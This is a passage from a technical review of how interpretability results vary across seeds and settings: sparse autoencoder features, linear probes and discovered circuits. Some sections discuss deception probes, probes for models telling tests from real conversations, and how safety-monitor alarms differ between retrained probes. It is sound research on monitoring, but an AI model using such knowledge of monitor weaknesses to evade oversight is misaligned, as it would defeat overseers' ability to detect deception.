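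This variation matters for a weaker version of the argument, which treats a missing match as evidence against a feature rather than proof. Suppose real features recur with probability 0.75 and noise with probability 0.05. One missing match multiplies the odds that a feature is real by 0.25/0.95, or 0.26, so a feature that had an 80% chance of being real would drop to 51%. Ten missing matches would make the feature very unlikely to be real, but only if every real feature had the same 0.75 chance of recurring. A real feature that SAEs nearly always miss would fail to recur as often as noise does.

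Unstable features matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by switching off randomly chosen groups of features. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features. Switching off the unstable features barely worsened the reconstruction, whereas switching off the stable ones did much more harm. The same was true of GPT-2's next-word predictions when they were computed from the altered reconstructions. How often the features are active can't explain the difference, because four unstable features are active more often in total than one stable feature. How strongly they activate may explain part of it, since more of the stable features had very large activations.

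The two groups' labels also differed. Among features whose labels predicted their activity well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar phrases. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 identified a feature's group from its label alone with 88% accuracy. Substring features may be less stable because words can be grouped by their letters in many ways, and few of those groupings are clearly better than the rest.

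Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether the unstable features of different runs occupy the same part of the activation space. The unstable features of one run effectively filled 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions of one run's unstable features captured another run's unstable features almost as well as the ones they came from.

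This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the spaces have 450 to 500 dimensions, 59–65% of the total, and a random space of that size would capture the same share of any feature. Only agreement between much smaller spaces would be surprising. The other test is more convincing. A linear classifier trained on one run to pick out the features that never recurred, using only their directions, worked about as well on other runs. Its F1 score, which combines missed features and false alarms, was about 0.73, whereas labeling every feature non-recurring would score below 0.2.

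### A model with a known answer

To test whether a shared low-dimensional space could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. But the space those features spanned was more similar between runs than chance would produce.

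This supports their explanation, but a rotation within the plane can't be the whole cause. A random direction in a plane has a 25% chance of having a cosine of at least 0.7 with a given direction. If a second run had placed 20 features at random in the plane, at least one would match with probability $1-0.75^{20}$, or 99.7%. The SAEs must have put few features in the plane or mixed its directions with others. In a larger space, a different choice of axes can more easily leave a feature without a match. In ten dimensions, the chance that at least one of 20 random directions matches is only about 15%.

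The artificial data also had one correct answer, which the SAEs failed to find. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered part of it by taking inputs with exactly one unstable feature active, subtracting the estimated contribution of the stable features, and clustering what was left. They needed to know the number of hidden features in advance, so this isn't yet a practical method. But the result shows that two runs can divide a plane differently even when the data contain enough information to choose between them. In such a case, neither run has found the correct division.

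The researchers also say that their experiments don't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises in this way.

### Testing for noise and for missed features

Some features that do not recur are probably noise. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatically written labels could still score well. Low recurrence across a whole dictionary is therefore a useful warning that label scores alone would not provide. In the conference version of the paper, they recommend stability as "a practical faithfulness filter and null check". The random-weights experiment supports using it as a null check. Using it to filter single features is riskier, because this would also remove real features that SAEs often miss.

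If non-recurring features came only from stopping too early, longer training should eliminate them. In the GPT-2 setting, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Larger dictionaries helped in some places and not in others:

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 22% | 16% | 9% |
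| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6% | 10% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2% |

In the GPT-2 layer 4 results, the dictionary seems to have been too small to hold all the features. The other results don't rule out an incomplete search, because a larger dictionary also starts to pick up rarer features, which are harder to find. Runs agreed more when Choi and colleagues computed each input's activations more carefully, which is better evidence that the search is part of the problem. Across their artificial datasets, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds were also closer to the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90.

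Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested for missed features by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE lacked that information, and if it gets worse, the combined SAE now represents the same information twice. In one pair of GPT-2 SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 features had no close counterpart among the smaller one's 768. One of the 657 responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE had missed this feature, and its error rate rose by 0.59 when the phrase appeared, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE.

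The same test would work for comparing two seeds. In the hue example, adding run B's yellow feature to run A would make the reconstruction worse, because run A already represents yellow as red plus green. Adding a feature that run A had missed would improve the reconstruction.

The 0.7 cut-off that Gerasimov and colleagues use also comes from Leask and colleagues, who chose it for GPT-2 because features below it tended to add new information. For Gemma 2, they chose 0.4. A Gemma 2 feature whose best match has a cosine of 0.5 therefore counts as already represented under the 0.4 cut-off but as missing under the 0.7 cut-off.

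### Features made of other features

Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into smaller ones). The added features showed that small SAEs are incomplete. To test whether the features of large SAEs are atomic, they took an SAE with 49,152 features and trained a second SAE on its feature directions. The second SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four parts from a list of 2,304. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others.

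The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the split was far from exact. But a language model that saw descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Training SAEs for sparsity encourages such combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six features and use two at a time. A larger one can learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. Combinations also make features harder to match. A feature made of three equal parts at right angles has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each part, so a cut-off of 0.7 treats it as unrelated to all three.

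Peng and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their embedding models. A 4,096-feature SAE used one feature for both mathematical transforms and the *Transformers* films, while a larger SAE had a separate feature for each. The number of active features may explain part of the difference. Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew, while the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues used had about 35 to 44 at every size. Keeping the number nearly constant rewards combining concepts into one feature. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs, a broad feature also vanished at medium sizes and returned at larger ones, but it no longer vanished when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest. A feature can therefore vanish because the analyst chose a different sparsity, even if the model has a fixed list of features.

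### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts are probably not represented as single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, years, temperatures and colours along smooth curves and surfaces. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's answers changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

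An SAE could represent such a shape with a small group of features that spans it, or with separate features for different regions. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained mixed the two and used more features than the shape has dimensions. When the shape represented calendar years, some features followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others followed the decade. The researchers argue that different starting weights can therefore lead to "different but equally valid decompositions". They infer this from the geometry, since their experiments compared SAE designs and sparsity levels but did not compare seeds.

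If the features belong to a shared shape, an analyst has to group them before comparing runs. Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping features by similar direction worked poorly, and that grouping features active on the same inputs worked better. They still call this kind of grouping a workaround.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* describes an experiment that seems to count against shared spaces. When a feature had no close match in the other SAE, Karl Li tried to reproduce the effect of switching it off using a weighted sum of all the other SAE's features. This almost never worked. In three settings with 2,048, 1,222 and 544 such pairs, at most 11 pairs passed in any one setting.

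The hue example would fail this test too. With evenly spread hues, the best weighted sum of the red, green and blue contributions leaves an error of about 0.64 of the squared size of yellow's contribution, well above the pass mark of 0.25. The two runs have the same plane, but their features are active on different ranges of hues, and fixed weights can't correct for that. Li's result therefore doesn't rule out a shared space, but it shows that a shared space isn't enough to transfer an edit of one feature to another run. Switching off all three hue features would have the same effect in both runs, because it removes the hue completely.

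### Claims that survive

Claims about reconstruction hardly depend on whether individual features recur. Li's five SAEs, trained on one layer of the vision model DINOv2, all left between 10.4% and 10.5% of the variation unexplained. Yet only 12% of matched features had the same effect when switched off. Someone who needs only an accurate reconstruction could use any of the five.

Claims about frequent features as a group are also fairly safe, because such features tend to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from recurring features by pooling the features of many runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that recurred most and training them briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Some features drifted towards less reproducible directions during this training, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction and aren't just noise.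 The group average is weak evidence about any one frequent feature, so a claim about a particular feature still needs its own reruns.

The claim "this layer represents hue in a plane" can be true even if no two SAEs divide the plane in the same way. Repeated runs support a claim like this only if the space is small and the runs agree on it far more than the chance level of $r/d$. The analyst should also decide which features belong to the group before looking at the second run, because with thousands of features to choose from, some set will nearly always fit.

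The claim that the model represents hue as red, green and blue is not justified, because run B would support yellow, cyan and magenta equally well. Failing to find a feature with one SAE also doesn't show that the model lacks it. The smaller of Leask and colleagues' two GPT-2 SAEs had no feature for "make sure", but the larger one did.

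## Probes whose accuracy repeats while their directions do not

Most probes, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, can be checked against labelled examples. This makes it easy to compare the accuracy of two probes for the same property, and their accuracies are usually similar. But the probes can still have quite different directions in activation space, or make different predictions for the same input. Agreement on accuracy, direction or individual predictions is weak evidence of agreement on the other two, and different claims depend on different ones of these results.

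### Which probes depend on a seed

Some probes always give the same direction when fitted to the same examples. For instance, the direction of a *difference-of-means* probe is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones.

Logistic regression, a very common choice, behaves the same way if the analyst adds a penalty on large weights. For activations $x_i$ with labels $y_i=\pm 1$, training minimises

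$$\sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The sum never curves downwards, and the penalty adds an upward curvature of $\lambda$ in every direction of $w$, so the total has a single lowest point. Training reaches that point from any starting weights if it runs long enough.

Without the penalty, a probe's result can depend on where training starts and stops. If there are more dimensions than examples, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, and the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained linear probes without a penalty on 320 sentences to find out when a language model begins to tell moral from immoral acts by their context. Averaged over four seeds, this ability appeared at step 5,000 of the model's training, but the step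 ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 across single seeds. Probes for grammatical errors began to work at step 6,000, so the choice of seed could change which ability seemed to come first.

Multilayer probes, which have hidden units between the activations and the prediction, can have many local optima, so their starting weights affect the result however long training runs. The same is true of attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained each attention probe with three seeds and averaged the scores, but fitted their logistic regression and difference-of-means probes only once.

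### How much accuracy varies

The accuracy of repeated fits typically differs by about one percentage point. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, trained neural-network probes on an image generator's unfinished stages to predict what the finished picture would show. They fitted each probe three times, changing both the seed and the training examples each time. The median standard deviation was 0.75 points on one set of images and 0.78 on another, with a maximum of 3.5. The standard deviation was 9 points on the hardest group of handwritten digits, probably because one fit failed to train properly.

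These estimates are rough because they come from only three fits. For the two image sets with medians below one point, the typical 95% interval for the mean accuracy extended about 2.3 points on either side of the mean.

Results for language models are similar when the probe is tested on the kind of data it was trained on. These studies often report the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studied whether models represent the correctness of an answer, and found that the standard deviation of the AUC across data splits was less than 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. When probes were tested on a different dataset, the standard deviation reached about 0.20 for two models.

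*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) gives probe accuracies for seven models with three seeds each. The standard deviations range from 0 to 0.064. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 examples, so one changed prediction would move the accuracy by about two points. Probes on one Llama model scored exactly 0.625 with every seed, or 30 correct out of 48. On a yes-or-no task, two such probes could agree on every example or, if they shared no mistakes, disagree on 36.

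### Verdicts that change while accuracy stays the same

If a share $a$ of the verdicts change from right to wrong and a share $b$ change from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $|a-b|$, but the share of changed verdicts is $a+b$. The two kinds of change therefore offset each other in the accuracy figure.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured both quantities without retraining the probes. A language model's activations depend slightly on how many texts the computer processes together (the batch size) and on how precisely it stores numbers, because both affect rounding. Khatri trained 768 probes for film-review sentiment and spam on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then tested each probe at other batch sizes and precisions. For the final-layer probes, Khatri also compared the verdicts one by one:

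| Where the probe reads | Mean change in accuracy | Verdicts changed | Verdicts changed where the generated text differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.04 points | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 points | 0.87% | 3.8% |
| 10th generated token | 0.23 points | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 points | 2.8% | 12.9% |

At the 20th token, nine times as many verdicts changed as we would expect from the accuracy. The changes nearly cancelled out, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other. Most happened because rounding led the model to write different text. Where the recorded tokens matched, only 0.15% of verdicts changed. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. Khatri trained each probe only once, so the study doesn't show how many verdicts a new training seed would change.

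The number of changed verdicts also depends on how many inputs lie close to the decision boundary, and accuracy doesn't measure that. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned a model on three collections of text and trained probes on each version. Peak accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three. But when Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations, probes on the version trained on bare moral statements failed at an average noise level of 5.6, compared with 6.9 and 7.4 for the other two.

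Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive than these probes, because monitors have to keep false alarms rare on harder data. As an invented example, suppose a company screens 100,000 conversations a day and sends the 1,000 with the highest probe scores to human reviewers. It trains two probes on different samples of data. If their scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9, the two lists of 1,000 will have only about 540 conversations in common.

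Suppose also that each probe catches 80 of the 100 harmful conversations. Each then misses 20 and raises 920 false alarms, so both have an accuracy of 99.06%. Yet the probes classify about 920 conversations differently, so nearly half of the reviewers' list depends on which probe the company uses. The probes may have as few as 60 of their 80 correct detections in common.

The verdicts match on 99.1% of conversations because most conversations are far from the threshold. However, the two lists of flagged conversations have a Jaccard index of only 0.37, and Cohen's kappa is 0.54. For a monitor that rarely raises an alarm, agreement should therefore be measured on the alarms.

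### Ten probes for toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes to detect toxic responses from the activations of Gemma 3 1B. Each was a penalised logistic regression fitted to a different sample of 500 examples. The cosine between two probe directions averaged 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33. The cosine between unrelated directions in a space with more than 1,000 dimensions would rarely exceed 0.1, so the probe directions are related but far from identical. The probes still detected toxicity well, and after ordinary fine-tuning of the model, two groups of probes trained on separate samples had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.96.

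The directions probably differ because of sampling noise, since 500 examples are few for fitting more than 1,000 weights. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the probes may have reached different local minima, but that can't be the explanation, because penalised logistic regression has only one minimum for each sample.

If sampling noise is the cause, averaging should reveal a common direction. Suppose each probe's direction is the sum of a shared part and an independent error, and any two probes have a cosine of $c$. Two averages of $k$ separate probes each then have a cosine of about

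$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)/k}$$

For $c=0.25$, two averages of ten probes each would have a cosine of 0.77, and averages of 57 would reach 0.95. Single probes can therefore agree poorly even when they share a direction that enough data would determine accurately.

The ordinary cosine can also make probes look more different than they are in use. It gives every dimension equal weight, even those in which the activations hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, instead used a *Mahalanobis cosine*, which weights the dimensions by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

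$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The Mahalanobis cosine between two probe directions, computed with the covariance of a set of activations, is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those activations. For example, the directions $(1,2,0)$ and $(1,0,2)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0.2, but if the activations are uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the other two, their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.96.

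Ying and colleagues trained probes on different kinds of true and false statements and tested each probe on the other kinds. The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well they transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Wehner and Fritz report only the ordinary cosine, so their probes' scores may agree much more than you would expect from a cosine of 0.25.

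### The wording of the training prompt

Drawing new examples doesn't test the choices made in producing them. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied deception probes trained on pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. Both instructions are followed by the start of the same true statement, presented as the model's own response. The probe learns to tell from the activations on that statement which instruction came before it.

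The researchers trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and tokens, and later repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUC came from each choice:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
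| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

These shares depend on which options the researchers included. They wrote dozens of prompt pairs but compared only three layers on Gemma, and a wider range of layers could have raised the layers' share. Even so, a probe could look stable when refitted on new facts, while a colleague who worded the instructions differently would get a much better or worse detector.

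The choice of prompt can change a probe's AUC substantially. On a test of lies told under pressure, the standard prompt gave an AUC of 0.37, so the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The best alternative reached 0.70. Over ten test sets, choosing the best prompt for each raised the mean AUC from 0.69 to 0.80. The 0.80 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the prompts after seeing the results, and a single prompt chosen on separate data reached only 0.72. When they split each test set in half, the best of 16 probes on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

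Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between kinds of deception. Scores from probes trained with prompts about evasion, exaggeration and white lies were highly correlated, whereas scores from probes for concealment, bluffing and outright lies were less so. A low correlation between a probe for white lies and one for concealment doesn't mean either has failed.

### Probes trained without labels

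Contrast-consistent search, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, looks for a model's representation of truth without labelled examples. The analyst turns each question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". The probe gives them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimises the average of

$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

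The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

This loss has no unique minimum. If a probe's two probabilities always add up to 1, reversing all its verdicts leaves the loss unchanged, so training can't determine which side means "true". A probe can also reach a low loss by tracking some other property that distinguishes the two statements. EleutherAI warns that results vary greatly between runs and that finding a good probe may take many trials.

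*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* describes an experiment with a character called Alice, an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the probes learned Alice's view instead of the truth. A probe that predicts her answers would agree with a truth probe on every topic except companies, where it would give the opposite answers. Choosing the run with the lowest loss wouldn't reliably select a truth probe, because the loss measures consistency and Alice's answers are consistent too.

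### Comparing with random directions

A direction may look meaningful only because many directions would look equally meaningful. To check for this, the analyst runs random directions through the same tests, including any selection of the best layer. If the analyst is also allowed to reverse a direction after seeing its score, even a random one will have an AUC of at least 0.5.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used this control to study whether six models represent the difference between a test and a real conversation. They built a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts. At the best layer, its AUC was above 0.7 for every model, and a comparison with a random probe supported the conclusion that the result was specific to evaluation.

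They then asked whether the probe's score predicted how strongly a model's written response showed awareness of being tested. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.188, for Qwen3-32B. Random directions reached 0.134 on the same model, so a correlation of this size is weak evidence of a real relationship, even with a thousand prompts. For four of the six models, random directions did better than the probe. The control therefore supported the claim that the activations separate tests from conversations, but gave little support to the claim that the probe's score is linked to what the models write.

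Heidari and colleagues ran the separation test with ten seeds, but the seeds changed only the test examples, and the direction stayed fixed. They found that the directions from three successive post-training stages of the Olmo 3 models had cosine similarities of at least 0.998. All three came from the same 16 prompt pairs, so this agreement doesn't show that different prompts would give the same direction.

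### What each claim needs

One probe that clearly beats suitable controls on new examples is enough to support the claim that activations contain information about a property, even if the probe's direction does not recur in other runs. Ying and colleagues trained a truth probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this several times. The first five probes had orthogonal directions by construction, yet all of them classified statements well across domains.

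A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. In the same study, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements performed close to chance when a model changed its answer to please the user, but a probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked well on these cases too.

The claim that a monitor works is about one probe, its threshold and the system it runs on. To support the claim, the probe must perform well on realistic inputs at that threshold, and its classifications must stay the same under normal changes in batch size and precision. The claim can hold even if another probe has a different direction. But if the operator plans to retrain the monitor after each model update, the claim also covers the training procedure, so the operator should compare the alarms of several retrained probes.

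Before a direction is called "the model's direction for deception", probes trained on different samples, with different prompts and by different methods should find nearly the same direction, and changing the activations along it should affect the model's behaviour as expected. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best direction depends on what it is for. On Llama 3.1 8B, logistic regression was better at detecting deception, while difference-of-means was better at steering the model towards or away from it. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. Both methods give the same direction every time on the same data, so rerunning either one would seem to confirm its result.

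Ying and colleagues also found that steering along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along a general truth direction made its answers slightly worse. A direction can therefore detect truth very well without being the one the model uses.

### Averaging probes that disagree

For detection, combining different probes often makes more sense than requiring them to agree. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) describes voting among models trained with different seeds as a safe use of seeds. As with sampling chains, averaging doesn't remove shared errors, so if every training sample links toxicity with swear words, the averaged probe will too.

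Wehner and Fritz tested a related idea by training a language model to prefer responses that their probes scored as less toxic. Probes that had played no part in this training then had an AUC of 0.94 if the training had used one probe and 0.99 if it had used ten. With a different training method, ten probes had no clear advantage, and Wehner and Fritz conclude that using many probes is largely unnecessary when retraining is possible. But probes newly trained after the preference training also had a higher AUC if that training had used ten probes (0.99) rather than one (0.93). These results come from a single seed, so they don't firmly establish either that ten probes help or that they are unnecessary. A useful comparison would be one probe trained on all 5,000 examples, which should also reduce sampling noise.

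Averaging is less suitable for probes that detect different things. Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining specialised deception probes, but if only the concealment probe reacts to a case of concealment, averaging it with 15 others could hide the signal. The operator could instead raise an alarm whenever any probe does. If 16 probes each had a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be 15%. Lowering the combined rate to 1% would require a rate of about 0.06% per probe. In the bell-curve example above, two versions of the same probe would share an even smaller fraction of their alarms at such a strict threshold.

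## How far discovered circuits change with data and settings

Circuit discovery requires a separate yes-or-no decision about every connection in the model, whereas a probe produces one direction. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and many of these decisions are close, so a different sample of sentences can change a large part of the circuit, and a different scoring method can change nearly all of it.

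### How small changes in score become large changes in the circuit

The estimate that Méloux and colleagues study is an average. For a connection $e$, let $S(e,x_i,x_i')$ be the effect measured on the original sentence $x_i$ and its corrupted version $x_i'$. The analyst averages this score over $n$ pairs of sentences,

$$\hat S(e)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(e,x_i,x_i')$$

and keeps the connections with the highest averages.

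Méloux and colleagues computed these scores exactly on GPT-2 small and found that a typical connection's score had a standard deviation across sentences of about half its mean. Exact scores take too long to compute for most purposes, so many researchers use *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which estimates them by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the model's answer. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

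An average over many sentences is more precise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 sentences has a standard error of 10% of the mean. An error of that size can still move a connection near the cut-off into or out of the circuit. Suppose scores are inversely proportional to the square root of rank, so that connection 200 scores half as much as connection 50. A 10% change in score then moves a connection by about 20% in rank, or 40 places at rank 200.

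More generally, suppose scores are proportional to $\text{rank}^{-a}$ and have a relative standard error of $\sigma$. For small errors, the share of each circuit that is missing from a circuit found with independent data is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{a\sqrt{\pi}}$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and $a=0.5$, two circuits of 200 connections would each have about 23 (11%) that the other lacks, for a Jaccard index of 0.80. If scores fell only with the fourth root of rank, the index would be 0.63, and raising it back to 0.80 would take four times as many sentences.

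The Jaccard index is also sensitive to single changes in very small circuits. Replacing one connection in a circuit of six lowers the index from 1 to 0.71. Most of the circuits in Méloux and colleagues' comparison of settings have between 3 and 30 connections.

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. The usual improvement on EAP, called EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted sentence to the original in $K$ steps. If $a_k$ is an activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient there, the score is

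$$\frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k$$

This gives every step equal weight, even if the activation hardly moves in most of them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose weighting each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

They tested both scores on four models and three tasks, with four samples of 1,000 sentences each time. Their version gave circuits that overlapped as much as or more than those from EAP-IG, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

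### Resampled, fresh and paraphrased data

To measure the effect of the data, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They used the "Anna and Tom" task, a task about the order of years, and a task that involves matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. They changed the data by generating fresh datasets, by paraphrasing the sentences, and by *bootstrap resampling*, which draws sentences from the original dataset with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. The mean Jaccard index was 0.56 for bootstrap resampling, 0.79 for fresh data and 0.80 for paraphrases.

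These averages don't all cover the same cases, because the verb task had no paraphrases. They also include a one-connection circuit in GPT-2 small that scored a perfect 1.00 under both bootstrap resampling and fresh data. Across the five combinations of model and task that were tested with all three kinds of change, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap between bootstrap and fresh data is even wider.

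This gap is surprising because bootstrap resampling is meant to imitate drawing fresh data. If a score has variance $v$ across sentences, its average over a fresh sample of $n$ sentences has variance $v/n$ around the true mean. A bootstrap average has almost the same variance around the original dataset's mean. Results from two bootstrap datasets should therefore differ about as much as results from two fresh datasets of the same size and kind.

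Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But fresh datasets contain sampling noise too, so this can't explain why circuits found on them agree more than circuits found on bootstrap resamples. For Llama 3.2 1B on the "Anna and Tom" task, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs under bootstrap resampling, but on only 15% with fresh data. A difference that large suggests that the original and generated sentences were quite different, probably in number or variety. Therefore, 0.56 is not a general estimate of what would happen if someone collected new sentences.

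*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for telling whether a noun refers to something living had an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0 across three seeds, even though the runs also used different data subsets.

### When two different circuits do the same job

Low overlap between circuits may mean only that a model has several routes to the same answer. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five Pythia models by having them continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. They used words of different frequencies and found three circuits for each of five conditions with ACDC, which goes through a model's connections one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output.

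Circuits from the same condition had a mean overlap of 0.79 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest. Circuits from different conditions overlapped just 0.01 to 0.03 less. Yet circuits found with common words mostly worked on rare words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

The disagreement was mainly in connections that appeared under only one condition. Just 1–2% of these were stable across repeated extractions, compared with 57–82% of the connections found under all five conditions. The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so it can be low even when a core set of connections is fairly stable.

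Wu and colleagues discovered a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences in the verb task. The circuits formed two groups according to sentence structure, with considerable overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one example, they applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent". The intervention was meant to favour plural verbs, but it pushed the model towards singular ones. The circuits were not interchangeable, even though a person would say both sentences involve the same task.

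If a dataset mixes sentence structures, a connection's average score depends on their proportions. Two analysts with different mixes could then get different circuits for "subject–verb agreement", however many sentences they collected. Reporting a separate circuit for each structure would help, as would testing each circuit on the other structures' data, because the overlap between two circuits doesn't show on its own whether they use different mechanisms or just redundant routes.

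Agreement also depends on the size of the components. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) describes circuits in two models of protein sequences, found with five seeds each. In one of the models, ESM-3, 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit appeared in at least four of the five. Only 3,394 of 9,461 individual neurons did. Repeated runs may therefore support the claim that a behaviour depends on certain attention heads without supporting a similar claim about single neurons.

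Quantities computed from a circuit can also be more stable than the circuit itself. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and averages the features' directions into vectors for steering the model. Across two samples of data, the circuits had a mean overlap of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, while the steering vectors had mean cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Someone who needs only the steering vector has less reason to worry about which connections are in the circuit.

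### Changing the settings on the same task

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the scoring method, the way of combining scores and the kind of corruption. Their results for GPT-2 small on the "Anna and Tom" task allow a rough comparison between the two sources of variation:

| What changes | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling (mean over pairs) | 0.67 |
| Fresh data (mean over pairs) | 0.88 |
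| Paraphrased sentences (mean over pairs) | 0.89 |
| Median of the scores instead of their sum | 1.00 |
| Gradients at the two end points only | 0.70 |
| Plain EAP | 0.39 |
| EAP-IG moving the activations instead of the inputs | 0.04 |

The last four rows compare single circuits with the one from standard EAP-IG. Some choices don't change the circuit, while others leave almost no overlap with the standard one. The circuit in the bottom row shared only one of its five connections with the standard circuit, which had 20.

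Similar cases occur in the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the task about years, two versions of EAP-IG that differed in how they combined scores and which corruption they used gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with 3 in common, for an index of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither is clearly better by this measure. On the "Anna and Tom" task, one pair had an index of 0.071, but both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs, so their low overlap is weak evidence about how much circuits that work would overlap.

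### Fifteen thousand combinations of settings

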